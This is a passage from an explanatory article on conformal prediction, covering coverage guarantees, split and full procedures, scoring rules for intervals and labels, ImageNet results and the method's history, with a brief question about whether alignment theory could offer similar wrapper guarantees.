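# Conformal prediction: how a coverage guarantee moved from statistical theory into applied machine learning, and whether alignment theory could follow

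## Point predictions, prediction sets and what a coverage guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a predictive model's output. It takes a trained model and a sample of cases with known answers, and returns a set of possible answers for each new case instead of a single one. The user picks a probability, often 90%, and the set contains the true answer with at least that probability. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works and assumes little about the data. Researchers now apply it to medicine, forecasting and language models.

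*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier that labels one photograph of a skin lesion "basal cell carcinoma", with a score of 0.51. This label is a point prediction, meaning a single answer, and here it is the one with the highest score. The score comes from softmax, the last step of most neural network classifiers, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, and people often read them that way.

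A doctor who sees only this answer and its score doesn't know how the model distributed the other 0.49 among the remaining diagnoses. In this example, 0.27 went to squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that spreads more readily, and 0.13 to seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The doctor also can't tell whether answers with a score of 0.51 are right half the time, more often, or less often. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats softmax scores as heuristic estimates of probability with no assurance of accuracy, since the model may have overfitted its training data.

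### A set in place of a single answer

A prediction set is the set of answers a method returns for one case instead of a single answer. In the example from Lu and colleagues, the set at the 90% level contains basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and seborrheic keratosis. Doctors already use such lists, which they call differential diagnoses, and in both cases a longer list means less certainty. One radiologist the researchers interviewed did not want bare percentages ("Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%") and preferred a few plain grades of confidence.

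When the answer is a number, the prediction set is usually an interval. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2008) use data from 24 iris flowers to predict the petal width of a new one from its sepal length. The point prediction, based on the most similar flowers, is 1.55 centimetres. The 92% interval runs from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 96% interval from 0.8 to 2.3. The true width was 1.4. Raising the level from 92% to 96% more than doubles the width of the interval, a fairly typical trade-off when the sample is small.

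Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, and a coverage guarantee is a proof that this probability is at least the level the user chose. With 90% coverage and a thousand new patients, about nine hundred of the sets will contain the right diagnosis and about a hundred will not, with nothing to show which ones are wrong. The 90% is also an average over all patients, so coverage can be higher for people with common conditions and much lower for people with rare ones.

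One way to build a 90% set is to add answers in order of their softmax scores, highest first, until the scores total at least 0.9. In the skin example the top three add up to 0.91, so this method would give the same three diseases. It works only if the scores are true probabilities, and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that in practice sets built this way miss their target because the scores are off. Conformal prediction corrects for the error by comparing the scores with known answers in a calibration set. This is a group of labelled cases that the developer uses to set the threshold for admitting an answer to the prediction set. The developer keeps these cases out of training because a model usually does better on the cases it learned from than on new ones. Calibration sets commonly contain about 500 cases.

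### When the past resembles the next case

A calibration set is a guide to the next patient only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they would be equally likely in any order. Shafer and Vovk explain this by imagining each case written on a tile, with the tiles shaken in a bag and drawn out one at a time. The cases are exchangeable if the order in which they actually arrived was no more likely than any other order the bag could produce. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are photographs picked at random from a single clinic's archive.

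Statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free because it holds whatever distribution the data come from, bell curve or not, as long as the data are exchangeable.

Shafer and Vovk tested conformal prediction with and without exchangeability on 9,298 pictures of handwritten digits, a standard test collection in machine learning. They predicted each digit from all the earlier ones, with a target of 95% coverage. When they shuffled the pictures first, which made them exchangeable, the prediction sets missed the true digit about 5% of the time. In the original order, the last 2,007 pictures differ systematically from the 7,291 before them, and the error rate on those last pictures rose to 8%.

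Eight per cent instead of five is a mild failure, and failures can be much worse. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used for calibration and those met in use. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when models of chronic kidney disease were applied to records from a different patient population, coverage was between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. For two of the models, nearly every set contained a single answer, so the output looked decisive but was wrong for about three patients in four. The researchers could detect this only because they had the true diagnoses for the second population, and a hospital without them would have seen only small sets that looked confident.

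A shift in the data can do damage even when the photographs look no different. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Corrado, Chou and colleagues, 2024) found that when a skin-image system meets data from a new source, a different mix of conditions causes more of its errors than patients' demographics or the way the pictures were taken. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reported the effect on coverage directly. On images of tissue samples, coverage failed when only the proportions of the labels changed, and also when the images came from clinics that had played no part in training or calibration. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it, but somebody has to collect and label new cases for each new setting.

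### Accuracy, calibrated probabilities and Bayesian intervals

Coverage and accuracy are both percentages of right answers, but a user can choose a coverage target and can only measure accuracy. Accuracy is how often a model's single top answer is correct. The skin-lesion classifiers of Mehrtens and colleagues, which chose among seven conditions, had an accuracy of about 78%, yet their prediction sets met coverage targets from that figure up towards 100% on test images from the same source. The sets met the higher targets by including more conditions, without any improvement in the classifiers.

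A bad model can therefore have excellent coverage. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of diseases, large enough that the sets contain the right one at the promised rate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the scores. Usefulness can vary enormously even at the same coverage and with only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with a 90% target in a task such as telling benign from malignant. One method might return a correct single answer for 80 patients in a hundred, both answers for ten, and a wrong single answer for the other ten. Another might return both answers for 90 patients and a wrong single answer for ten. Both methods have 90% coverage, but the second is nearly worthless to a clinician.

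Coverage is also different from calibration, a property of predicted probabilities that is easily confused with the "calibration set". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a model for yes-or-no questions as calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it assigns 20% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. Weather forecasters aim for this when they announce a 20% chance of rain. A coverage guarantee applies to a list of answers rather than to the probability of one answer, and it makes a single claim, at one level, about all cases together.

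A calibrated probability is sometimes more useful than a prediction set. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that when a classifier gives even its top answer a low probability, a 90% prediction set may have to include many classes. An expert may find it easier to review one answer with a calibrated probability of 40% than a list of fifteen answers.

A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. About 14% of the images in the skin collection that Lu and colleagues used show malignant lesions. A model that answered "14% chance of malignancy" for every image would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between patients. Calibration is also harder to certify than marginal coverage, the averaged kind described above. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a model's probabilities vary continuously, no finite sample can establish, without further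 assumptions, that their calibration error is small. Grouping the probabilities into a limited number of bins makes it possible to certify the binned error, but that error can be tiny while the real one is large. Marginal coverage doesn't have this problem, which is a large part of its appeal.

Asking a model how sure it is does not produce a calibrated number either, at least with cheaper models. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three low- to mid-priced general models on photographs that patients had taken. The models diagnosed each photograph and rated their own confidence from one to five. Diagnoses with the top rating matched one made by at least one of three dermatologists only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Dermatologists often disagree among themselves on such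 pictures, so these figures measure agreement rather than correctness. The average rating for the leading diagnosis was a little over four whether the dermatologists had found the case easy or hard. Conformal prediction could turn even these ratings into sets with valid coverage, but the sets would probably be about as large for easy photographs as for hard ones, because the ratings contain so little information about difficulty.

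The percentage in a Bayesian interval means something different from the percentage in a conformal guarantee. A Bayesian statistician starts with a model of how the data arise and a prior, a distribution expressing what they believed beforehand, and then updates on everything observed. The result is a probability distribution for the unknown answer, and a 90% interval is a range that holds 90% of it. That 90% applies to this patient, given this evidence, but it is only as good as the prior and the model.

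The 90% attached to a conformal prediction set describes the procedure's chance of success before anyone has seen the data. Shafer and Vovk explain that a 95% conformal method makes it safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 in advance that the set will contain the truth, but one may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set. In their example, which classifies irises into two species, one version of the method was right in 918 of 1,000 trials, consistent with its 92% level. However, 477 of the 1,000 sets contained both species, and 49 of the failures were empty sets. Anyone who sees a set with both species knows it must be right, and anyone who sees an empty set knows it must be wrong, so the 92% no longer applies.

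Bayesians object that a full probability based on all the available evidence is always preferable, even if it is partly subjective. Shafer and Vovk concede that their kind of confidence is a weaker statement, but argue that it is still useful to know that 95% of one's predictions are right, even without a 95% probability for each. The choice seems to depend on how the prediction will be used. If a biopsy result arrives, a probability distribution over diseases can be updated, but a set with 90% coverage comes with no rule for revising it. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) recommends using conformal methods as a final check on top of a probabilistic model, and carrying the model's distribution forward wherever later steps must update or reuse the uncertainty. The two can be combined because a Bayesian model can supply the conformal scores, as any other model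 can.

### Guarantees that leave the training alone

Datta and colleagues call conformal prediction a wrapper. A wrapper guarantee is computed from a trained model's outputs, with no change to the model's training. Lu and colleagues observe that many other ways of measuring uncertainty or reducing bias require a different loss function (the quantity that training minimises), a different architecture, or at least access to the training procedure. They add that makers of commercial medical devices would not allow outsiders such access. A hospital can use conformal prediction if it can run the device on its own labelled cases and see the scores.

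Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Alignment theory is the body of argument and mathematics about how to achieve this and how anyone could know it had been achieved. Most proposals in safety theory arguably require developers to change how they train models, for example by using another objective or source of feedback, though some, such as schemes for monitoring a finished model, do not. Conformal prediction requires no change to training, and it spread widely after some two decades with few users. Did it spread because it left training alone? If so, could alignment theorists produce wrapper guarantees of their own, which a developer could attach to a finished model to bound how often it acts against its developers' or users' intentions? The comparison may fail, because conformal prediction depends on cases with known right answers and on new cases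 exchangeable with them. It is far from clear that either is available for the behaviour that most worries alignment researchers.

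## How a held-out sample turns any trained model into one with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction, the version most people use, trains a model once and takes its threshold from the calibration set. Full conformal prediction, the original version, needs no separate calibration set but refits the model for every candidate answer. The same short argument about ranks proves coverage for both.

### Training once and setting a threshold

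Both versions need a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case according to the model. When the answer is a number, the simplest score is the absolute residual, which is the distance between the candidate answer and the model's prediction. Let n be the number of calibration cases and α the error rate the user will accept, so that α = 0.1 means 90% coverage. In their 2024 textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the split procedure in essentially these steps:

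1. Train a model on one part of the data and fix the score.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the true answer.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a model estimates the weight of apples from photographs, and a grower calibrates it by weighing 19 apples picked at random from the crop. The model's errors on them, in grams from smallest to largest, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 19, 21, 24, 28, 35 and 50. For 90% coverage, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 35 grams. If the model estimates that the next apple weighs 150 grams, the prediction set is every weight within 35 grams of that, from 115 to 185 grams.

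The grower can't skip the held-out sample and use the model's errors on its training apples. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals built from training errors can fall far short of their target coverage. Tibshirani (2022), in the lecture slides *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, describes this as broken symmetry. The model has seen the training answers but not the new one, so the new error is not exchangeable with the training errors.

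The training data themselves can come from almost anywhere, since only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable.

Someone who trains the model from scratch has to divide one dataset between training and calibration. Lei and colleagues use equal halves, and suggest giving training the larger share when the model is complex. Because the division is random, two analysts with the same data and model can get different intervals. One remedy is to make several splits, compute an interval from each at a higher coverage level, and keep only the values that all the intervals share. Lei and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this gives a wider interval than one split does, and they recommend a single split.

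### Why the rank of one score is enough

The n calibration scores and the score of the new case's true answer, which is still unknown, make n + 1 numbers. The model and the scoring rule were fixed in advance and the cases are exchangeable, so the scores are exchangeable too. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1).

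The new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration score. That calibration score is the threshold, and the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the answer's score does not exceed the threshold. So coverage is k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one,

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the true answer ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

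For the apples, coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. With 500 calibration cases it can't exceed 90.2%.

The lower bound on coverage holds even when scores are tied, but the upper bound holds only when there are no ties. If a classifier gives every answer the same score, the threshold equals that score, so the prediction set includes every answer and coverage is 100% whatever level the user chose. Lei and colleagues, who proved the upper bound, note that breaking ties at random restores it.

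The "+ 1" in the position of the threshold matters in small samples. Suppose the target is 90% coverage and there are ten calibration cases. The ninth smallest score has 90% of the calibration scores at or below it, but a new case would score at or below it with probability 9/11, about 82%. With the "+ 1", the position is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to ten, and coverage is 10/11, about 91%.

The argument holds for any model, good or bad, but it requires the score to treat the calibration cases and the new case alike. A developer who picks the model with the smallest errors on the calibration set and then calibrates on the same cases breaks this condition, because the choice already depends on those answers. Tuning on separate cases avoids the problem. The 90% probability is also an average over calibration sets, so one sample of 19 apples may give somewhat more or less.

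### The smallest usable calibration set

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so it exists only if k ≤ n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. A finite threshold therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer cases, Angelopoulos and Bates set the threshold to infinity. The set then contains every possible answer, so the guarantee holds trivially.

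The 19 apples are just enough for 95% coverage. At that level k is 19, so the threshold is the largest error, 50 grams, and the interval for the next apple runs from 100 to 200 grams. At 99%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the only valid interval includes every weight. With the minimum sample size, the threshold depends only on the largest error, so one apple weighed wrongly could widen every interval the grower produces.

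A better model doesn't reduce the number of labelled cases needed, because the formula contains only α. Limiting errors to one in a million this way would require 999,999 cases.

### Refitting for every candidate answer

Splitting has a statistical cost, because the model learns from only part of the data and the threshold comes from the rest. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both. The difficulty is that the new case must then join the training data on equal terms with the others, and its answer is unknown. The solution is to try every answer in turn. For each candidate:

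1. Attach the candidate to the new case, as if it were the true answer, and add the case to the n old ones.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 cases.
3. Compute the score of each of the n + 1 cases under this model.
4. Keep the candidate if the new case's score is among the k smallest.

In the round where the procedure tries the true answer, the model has trained on n + 1 exchangeable cases. The scores are then exchangeable too, as long as the training procedure doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and the rank argument applies as before. Split conformal prediction doesn't have this requirement. The rounds with wrong answers affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

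Each round tests the hypothesis that the candidate is the true answer. The p-value is the fraction of the n + 1 cases that score at least as high as the new one, and the prediction set contains the candidates whose p-value is above α.

Shafer and Vovk work through an example small enough to check by hand. In 1900 Emanuel Czuber's students repeatedly drew a ball from an urn of six, replacing it each time, and recorded how often ball number one came up in each hundred draws. The first 19 counts lie between 10 and 22, and the task is to predict the twentieth at the 95% level. For each candidate value, the model is the average of the 19 counts and the candidate, and the score is the distance from that average. A candidate is excluded if it has the highest score of the twenty. With a candidate of 23, the average is 16.85. The candidate is 6.15 away and the earlier count of 10 is 6.85 away, so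 23 stays in. With a candidate of 24, the average is 16.9. The candidate is 7.1 away and the count of 10 is only 6.9 away, so 24 is excluded. The resulting interval runs from 10 to 23, and the actual count was 16. The classical formula of the statistician R. A. Fisher, which assumes that the data follow a bell curve, gives the same whole numbers, so dropping that assumption did not widen the interval in this case.

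Refitting most models takes much more computation than recomputing an average. Full conformal prediction needs one fit for each candidate answer and each new case. With ten possible labels and 1,000 new photographs, it needs 10,000 fits, while split conformal prediction needs one. When the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so Lei and colleagues try only a grid of values, and a grid of 100 means 100 fits per case. Angelopoulos and Bates give the number of fits for K labels as (n + 1) × K, but the procedure they describe needs only K for each new case. The larger figure would suit a score that compares each case with a model trained on all the others, which needs a separate fit for every case left out. Algebraic shortcuts exist for a few simple models such as linear regression, but full conformal prediction is impractical for a large neural network.

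The jackknife+ is a compromise between split and full conformal prediction. It fits n models, each with a different case left out, and records each model's error on its missing case. For a new case, it widens each model's prediction by that model's own error and takes the ends of the interval from the ranked results. The older jackknife instead adds and subtracts a typical error of this kind around the prediction of one model trained on all the data, and has no guarantee in finite samples. The jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a user who asks for 90% is guaranteed only 80%. However, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, found that coverage in their experiments was typically at least 1 − α.

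### Scores for numerical answers

The absolute residual gives every case an interval of the same width. Some cases are usually harder to predict than others, so the intervals for the easier ones are wider than necessary. One remedy is to divide each residual by an estimate of the typical error for similar inputs. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus the threshold times that estimate, so it is wider where the model is usually less accurate. In a simulated example from Lei and colleagues that Tibshirani reproduces, this cut the average interval length from 1.25 to 1.11, with coverage at about 90% in both cases. The estimate can be hard to get, though. A very flexible model, for example, may have training errors too small to estimate it from.

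Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that predicts two quantiles of the answer. For 90% coverage, these are the weight that 5% of apples with this appearance would fall below and the weight that 95% would fall below. If the model were perfect, the range between them would already be a 90% interval. The score measures how far the true answer lies outside this range, and is negative when the answer lies inside:

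score = the larger of (lower quantile − answer) and (answer − upper quantile).

Calibration then moves both ends of the range outward by the threshold. If the model's range for an apple is 130 to 165 grams and the threshold is 6, the interval becomes 124 to 171. If the model's ranges were too wide, the threshold is negative. A threshold of −4 would shrink the interval to 134 to 161. The intervals can vary in width from case to case and needn't be symmetric around a central prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this score to the scaled residual where it is available.

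The guarantee requires no change to training, but using quantiles, one of the best ways to get informative intervals, can require one. A model learns quantiles only if its developer trains it with a loss function made for them, so a model trained to predict an average doesn't produce them. Someone who can't retrain the model has to use residuals or build a second model alongside it.

### Scores for labels

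For a classifier, the simplest score is one minus the softmax value of the candidate label. In the skin-lesion example of the previous section, basal cell carcinoma had a softmax value of 0.51, squamous cell carcinoma 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis 0.13, so their scores are 0.49, 0.73 and 0.87. If the calibration threshold were 0.80, the prediction set would contain every label with a softmax value of at least 0.20, which here means the two cancers.

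Romano and colleagues object that this rule applies the same cut-off to easy and hard cases. If ten labels for an image each get a value of 0.10, the classifier's output doesn't favor any of them and a long list would be appropriate, but the set is empty because no label reaches 0.20. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the rule gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to leave out the true answer too often in hard groups of cases and to produce larger sets than needed in easy ones.

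Romano and colleagues proposed a different score, used in a method called adaptive prediction sets (APS). If the true probability of every label were known, adding labels from the most probable down until they total at least 90% would give 90% coverage. APS follows this procedure with the classifier's softmax values. A label's score is its own softmax value plus those of all labels ranked above it, which gives 0.51, 0.78 and 0.91 for the three skin conditions. If the softmax values were true probabilities, the threshold for 90% coverage would be about 0.90. If they are off, calibration adjusts the threshold. For example, if sets need a total softmax value of 0.93 to cover 90% of the calibration cases, the threshold becomes 0.93.

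APS also has a random step, because each label adds its whole probability to the set's coverage and can push it past the target. Suppose the target coverage is 50% and the top label has a probability of 0.6. Always returning that label would give 60% coverage, so the oracle randomly returns an empty set one time in six, which lowers coverage to 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Many practitioners skip this step and accept slightly larger sets.

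APS has a more serious drawback when there are many labels. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a classifier spreads a little of its softmax total over hundreds of labels that are almost certainly wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* that the order of these unlikely labels is mostly due to chance. When the true label is far down the list for some calibration images, APS has to set a high threshold, which lets dozens of irrelevant labels into the prediction sets.

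Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty to the APS scores of labels far down the list. The penalty is λ for each place below a chosen rank. If that rank is five, the sixth label's score rises by λ and the seventh's by 2λ, so each enters the set only if its increased score is still within the threshold. The developer can choose any λ and rank without affecting the guarantee, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the calibration cases.

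### Same coverage, very different sets

Suppose the grower has a second model, which ignores the photograph and predicts 150 grams for every apple. Its errors on the 19 calibration apples are larger, and perhaps the 18th smallest is 80 grams. Every apple then gets the interval from 70 to 230 grams. Coverage is still 90%, as with the good model, because the proof uses only the rank of the new error among the calibration errors. The interval describes the whole crop fairly, but it contains no information about the particular apple in the photograph.

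Shafer and Vovk call a method valid if its prediction sets contain the truth as often as promised, and efficient if those sets are usually small.

In simulations that Tibshirani also presents, Lei and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to five regression methods under many different settings, with 200 cases and 2,000 input variables. Coverage was almost exactly 90% every time, whichever method they used and however well they had tuned it, but the average length of the intervals rose and fell with the method's error on new data. Tibshirani's explanation is that a poor method's intervals include ranges of values where the answer rarely falls, which makes them longer without making them right more often.

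Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same result for real classifiers on ImageNet. They tested nine classifiers and ran 100 trials, each time drawing 20,000 images for calibration and another 20,000 for testing. They then repeated the test on ImageNet-V2, a smaller collection on which the same classifiers make more mistakes, using 5,000 of its images for calibration. This table gives the set sizes for four of the nine classifiers. The target coverage was 90%, and actual coverage was between 89.9% and 90.1% for every entry.

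| Classifier | Accuracy of top answer | Average APS set | Average RAPS set | Average RAPS set, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79% | 19.7 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 16.2 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Inception | 70% | 89.1 | 5.3 | 20.5 |
| ShuffleNet | 69% | 31.9 | 5.1 | 22.5 |

Prediction sets built from purely random scores would need to contain about 900 of the 1,000 labels on average to reach 90% coverage, while sets from ResNeXt-101 with RAPS average two.

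The size of the prediction sets can depend as much on the score as on the classifier. ResNet-18, Inception and ShuffleNet differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point, yet their APS sets average from 16 to 89 labels, presumably because some classifiers assign noisier probabilities to unlikely labels. The penalty in RAPS removes most of this difference. On ImageNet-V2, recalibration kept coverage at 90% even though the classifiers had been trained on other images, but the RAPS sets became 3 to 4.5 times as large.

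A small average set size is not a sufficient goal either. With ResNeXt-101, returning the same number of top labels for every image (or switching between two neighbouring numbers to reach exactly 90% coverage) would take an average of only 2.4 labels, far fewer than APS. But the length of a constant-length list doesn't show which images are difficult. RAPS begins to have the same problem when the penalty is heavy. With the strongest penalty that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried on another classifier, ResNet-152, no set had more than six labels, and the sets with four to six contained the true label only 83% of the time. Coverage over all images was still 90% because the shorter sets, which mostly went to easier images, contained the true label more than 90% of the time.

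## Why the method stayed obscure for two decades and how it spread

The first paper on conformal prediction appeared in 1998, and the ImageNet experiments in the previous section date from 2020. The method came from the theory of what makes a sequence random, a branch of mathematics with no obvious connection to photographs or neural networks.

### From random sequences to prediction

In 1980 Vladimir Vovk became a student of Andrei Kolmogorov at Moscow University. Kolmogorov had given probability theory its axioms in 1933, and since the 1960s had been working out what randomness means for finite sequences, because nobody ever observes an infinite one. He treated a sequence of ones and zeros as random if its shortest description was close to the maximum length for sequences with the same number of each. For example, most sequences with exactly 500 ones and 500 zeros need about 995 binary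 digits to specify, but one that alternates between 1 and 0 needs only a short program.

Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls arguing as a student that this definition captures exchangeability and not independent draws from one distribution. The two can differ in finite samples. A shuffled deck of cards numbered 1 to 52 is exchangeable, but it doesn't look like 52 independent draws, which would almost certainly repeat some numbers. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Alexander Gammerman later proved that in classification with few labels, any method that is valid for independent draws can be turned into a conformal one, which relies only on exchangeability, without losing much precision.

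The nonconformity score comes from the same theory, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. The item that fits worst with the rest is the easiest to single out. In a long row of 0s with a single 1, for example, a short program can pick out the 1, but picking out a particular 0 requires giving its position.

Vovk met Gammerman at a conference in Barcelona in March 1995. Gammerman was about to become head of computer science at Royal Holloway and was recruiting for a new machine-learning group. Vovk had found it hard to make a living from science in Russia, and he moved to Britain in June 1996. Gammerman had already hired Vladimir Vapnik, who was developing support vector machines, then among the most successful methods in machine learning. The three talked a great deal that summer. Vovk had considered the assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution too narrow to take seriously.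 Vapnik relied on it so completely that he often didn't mention it, and Vovk came to see it as the most fundamental assumption in the field.

Vovk then applied the theory of random sequences to Vapnik's problem. The method tries each possible label for a new case and assesses how random the whole sequence looks with that label. A label that makes the sequence look less random is less plausible. Kolmogorov's measure of randomness would be ideal for this, but no computer can calculate it, so the group replaced it with a quantity that a support vector machine already computes.

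A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and the boundary depends only on the cases hardest to place, called support vectors. In their 1998 paper, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik gave support vectors a score of one and all other cases zero. In a set of 100 cases, including the new one with its candidate label, four might be support vectors. If the new case is among the four, only 4% of the cases fit as badly as it does, and a method with 95% coverage rejects the label.

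This version could handle only two classes, and the 1998 paper mostly used what are now called e-values instead of p-values. In 1999 Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders published the general method, which used p-values and allowed scores other than zero and one.

They later learned that others had come close to the idea before them. Glenn Shafer, a statistician who became one of Vovk's main co-authors, describes this earlier work in the discussion printed with *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007). In the 1940s Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey used permutation arguments to build tolerance regions, which are ranges meant to hold a stated share of a population. Donald Fraser and J. H. B. Kemperman made prediction regions in the same way in the 1950s, without using input variables. Kei Takeuchi added input variables in the early 1970s, lectured on the result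 at Stanford and published it in a Japanese book in 1975, but nobody took it up.

### A cheap version, a name and a book

In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman published split conformal prediction under the name "inductive confidence machines". That year the group also proved a stronger result for the online setting, where the method predicts one case at a time and receives each true answer before the next prediction. Errors in this setting are independent, so over a long run the share of wrong sets settles close to the chosen error rate.

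Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book came out in 2005. Gammerman and Vovk presented the method to the British Computer Society in June 2006. Shafer gave a lecture in San Diego in February 2007, which he and Vovk turned into their 2008 tutorial.

By then the group had evidence on real data as well as proofs. On the 9,298 handwritten digits described earlier, Gammerman and Vovk counted 470 errors at the 95% level, where they expected 465, and 107 at the 99% level, where they expected 93. Vapnik credited them with a new paradigm in pattern recognition. Philip Long, a researcher at Google, called conformal prediction "a beautiful and powerful idea". Most of the field did not pay attention until more than a decade later.

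### Cancer samples and drug candidates

Two early users, Zhiyuan Luo and Tony Bellotti, also at Royal Holloway, worked with Cancer Research UK's Children's Cancer Group to apply the method to microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a sample of cells. Leukaemia has many subtypes, and researchers had only a few samples of some. Luo and Bellotti complained that with so little data, the usual confidence intervals for a classifier's accuracy were often too wide to show whether it was reliable. They also wanted a statement about each patient, which an overall accuracy figure can't give.

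Drug discovery had a similar need. Chemists use models to predict whether a compound is toxic or biologically active, then confirm the prediction with costly laboratory tests. A short tutorial from Sweden, *conformal prediction* (Linusson and Johansson, 2014), opens with the example of a new drug candidate. A classifier labels it non-toxic, and another model puts the probability of this at 80%, but the chemist cannot tell how good that estimate is. With prediction sets, a company could test only the compounds whose sets contain both labels and accept a known error rate on the rest.

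Nguyen, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'*, report that the drug company AstraZeneca has deployed conformal methods to reduce the number of compounds it must test. They cite a 2017 paper by Paolo Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and Gammerman on predicting the activity of chemical compounds. They don't say how many tests this saved, so their report doesn't measure the method's benefit. It also comes from people close to the method, since Gammerman and Vovk co-wrote the preface.

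Papadopoulos and colleagues founded an annual symposium for these users in Greece in 2012, and it still meets. Outside this community, conformal prediction was little known. In a 2016 post, Scott Locklin called it "the best machine learning idea you never heard of".

### How statisticians took it up

The spread through American statistics departments started at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Shalizi (2011), a statistician there, reviewed the 2005 book in *Books to Read While the Algae Grow in Your Fur, August 2011* and thanked a colleague, Larry Wasserman, for discussing some extensions "which he really ought to publish". Wasserman and Jing Lei published them over the next few years. Shalizi's notebook *Conformal Prediction* (2022) lists their 2011 paper with James Robins, a 2012 paper on prediction bands, and a 2013 paper with Alessandro Rinaldo on data in the form of whole curves.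 The 2016 paper on regression by Tibshirani, Lei, Wasserman and others, which supplied several results in the previous section, appeared in a leading statistics journal in 2018.

These papers also changed the language. Vovk's group wrote about "bags" of examples and transductive inference, while the Carnegie Mellon group used terms familiar to statisticians, such as residuals, regression and prediction intervals. Fontana, Zeni and Vantini (2020) found the field's notation inconsistent when they reviewed it in *Conformal Prediction*, and they chose Lei's notation to stay faithful to the statistical tradition.

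Angelopoulos and Bates say that Lei and Wasserman's group introduced the method to them and to Rina Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani. In 2019 Candès, at Stanford, published conformalized quantile regression with Yaniv Romano and Evan Patterson. Barber, at Chicago, worked with Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani on the jackknife+ and on a version of conformal prediction for one kind of distribution shift. At Berkeley, Angelopoulos and Bates joined Jitendra Malik and Michael Jordan to apply the method to large image classifiers. In lecture slides, Candès (2020) names Vovk, Lei and Wasserman as pioneers.

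Angelopoulos and Bates posted the first version of their *Gentle Introduction* in July 2021. The paper starts with an already trained classifier, gives the calibration step in a few lines of Python, and supplies notebooks that run each example on real data. The theory of full conformal prediction comes near the end.

That month the International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a workshop on distribution-free methods. Hullman attended part of it and wrote in *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* (2021) that the claims seemed almost too good to be true. Angelopoulos replied in the comments that many hundreds of people had taken part and that he had not realized so many were interested.

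### Papers, downloads and running systems

Wide adoption of conformal prediction can mean that researchers write about it, programmers install it or organisations depend on it. There is much better evidence that researchers write about it than that organisations depend on it.

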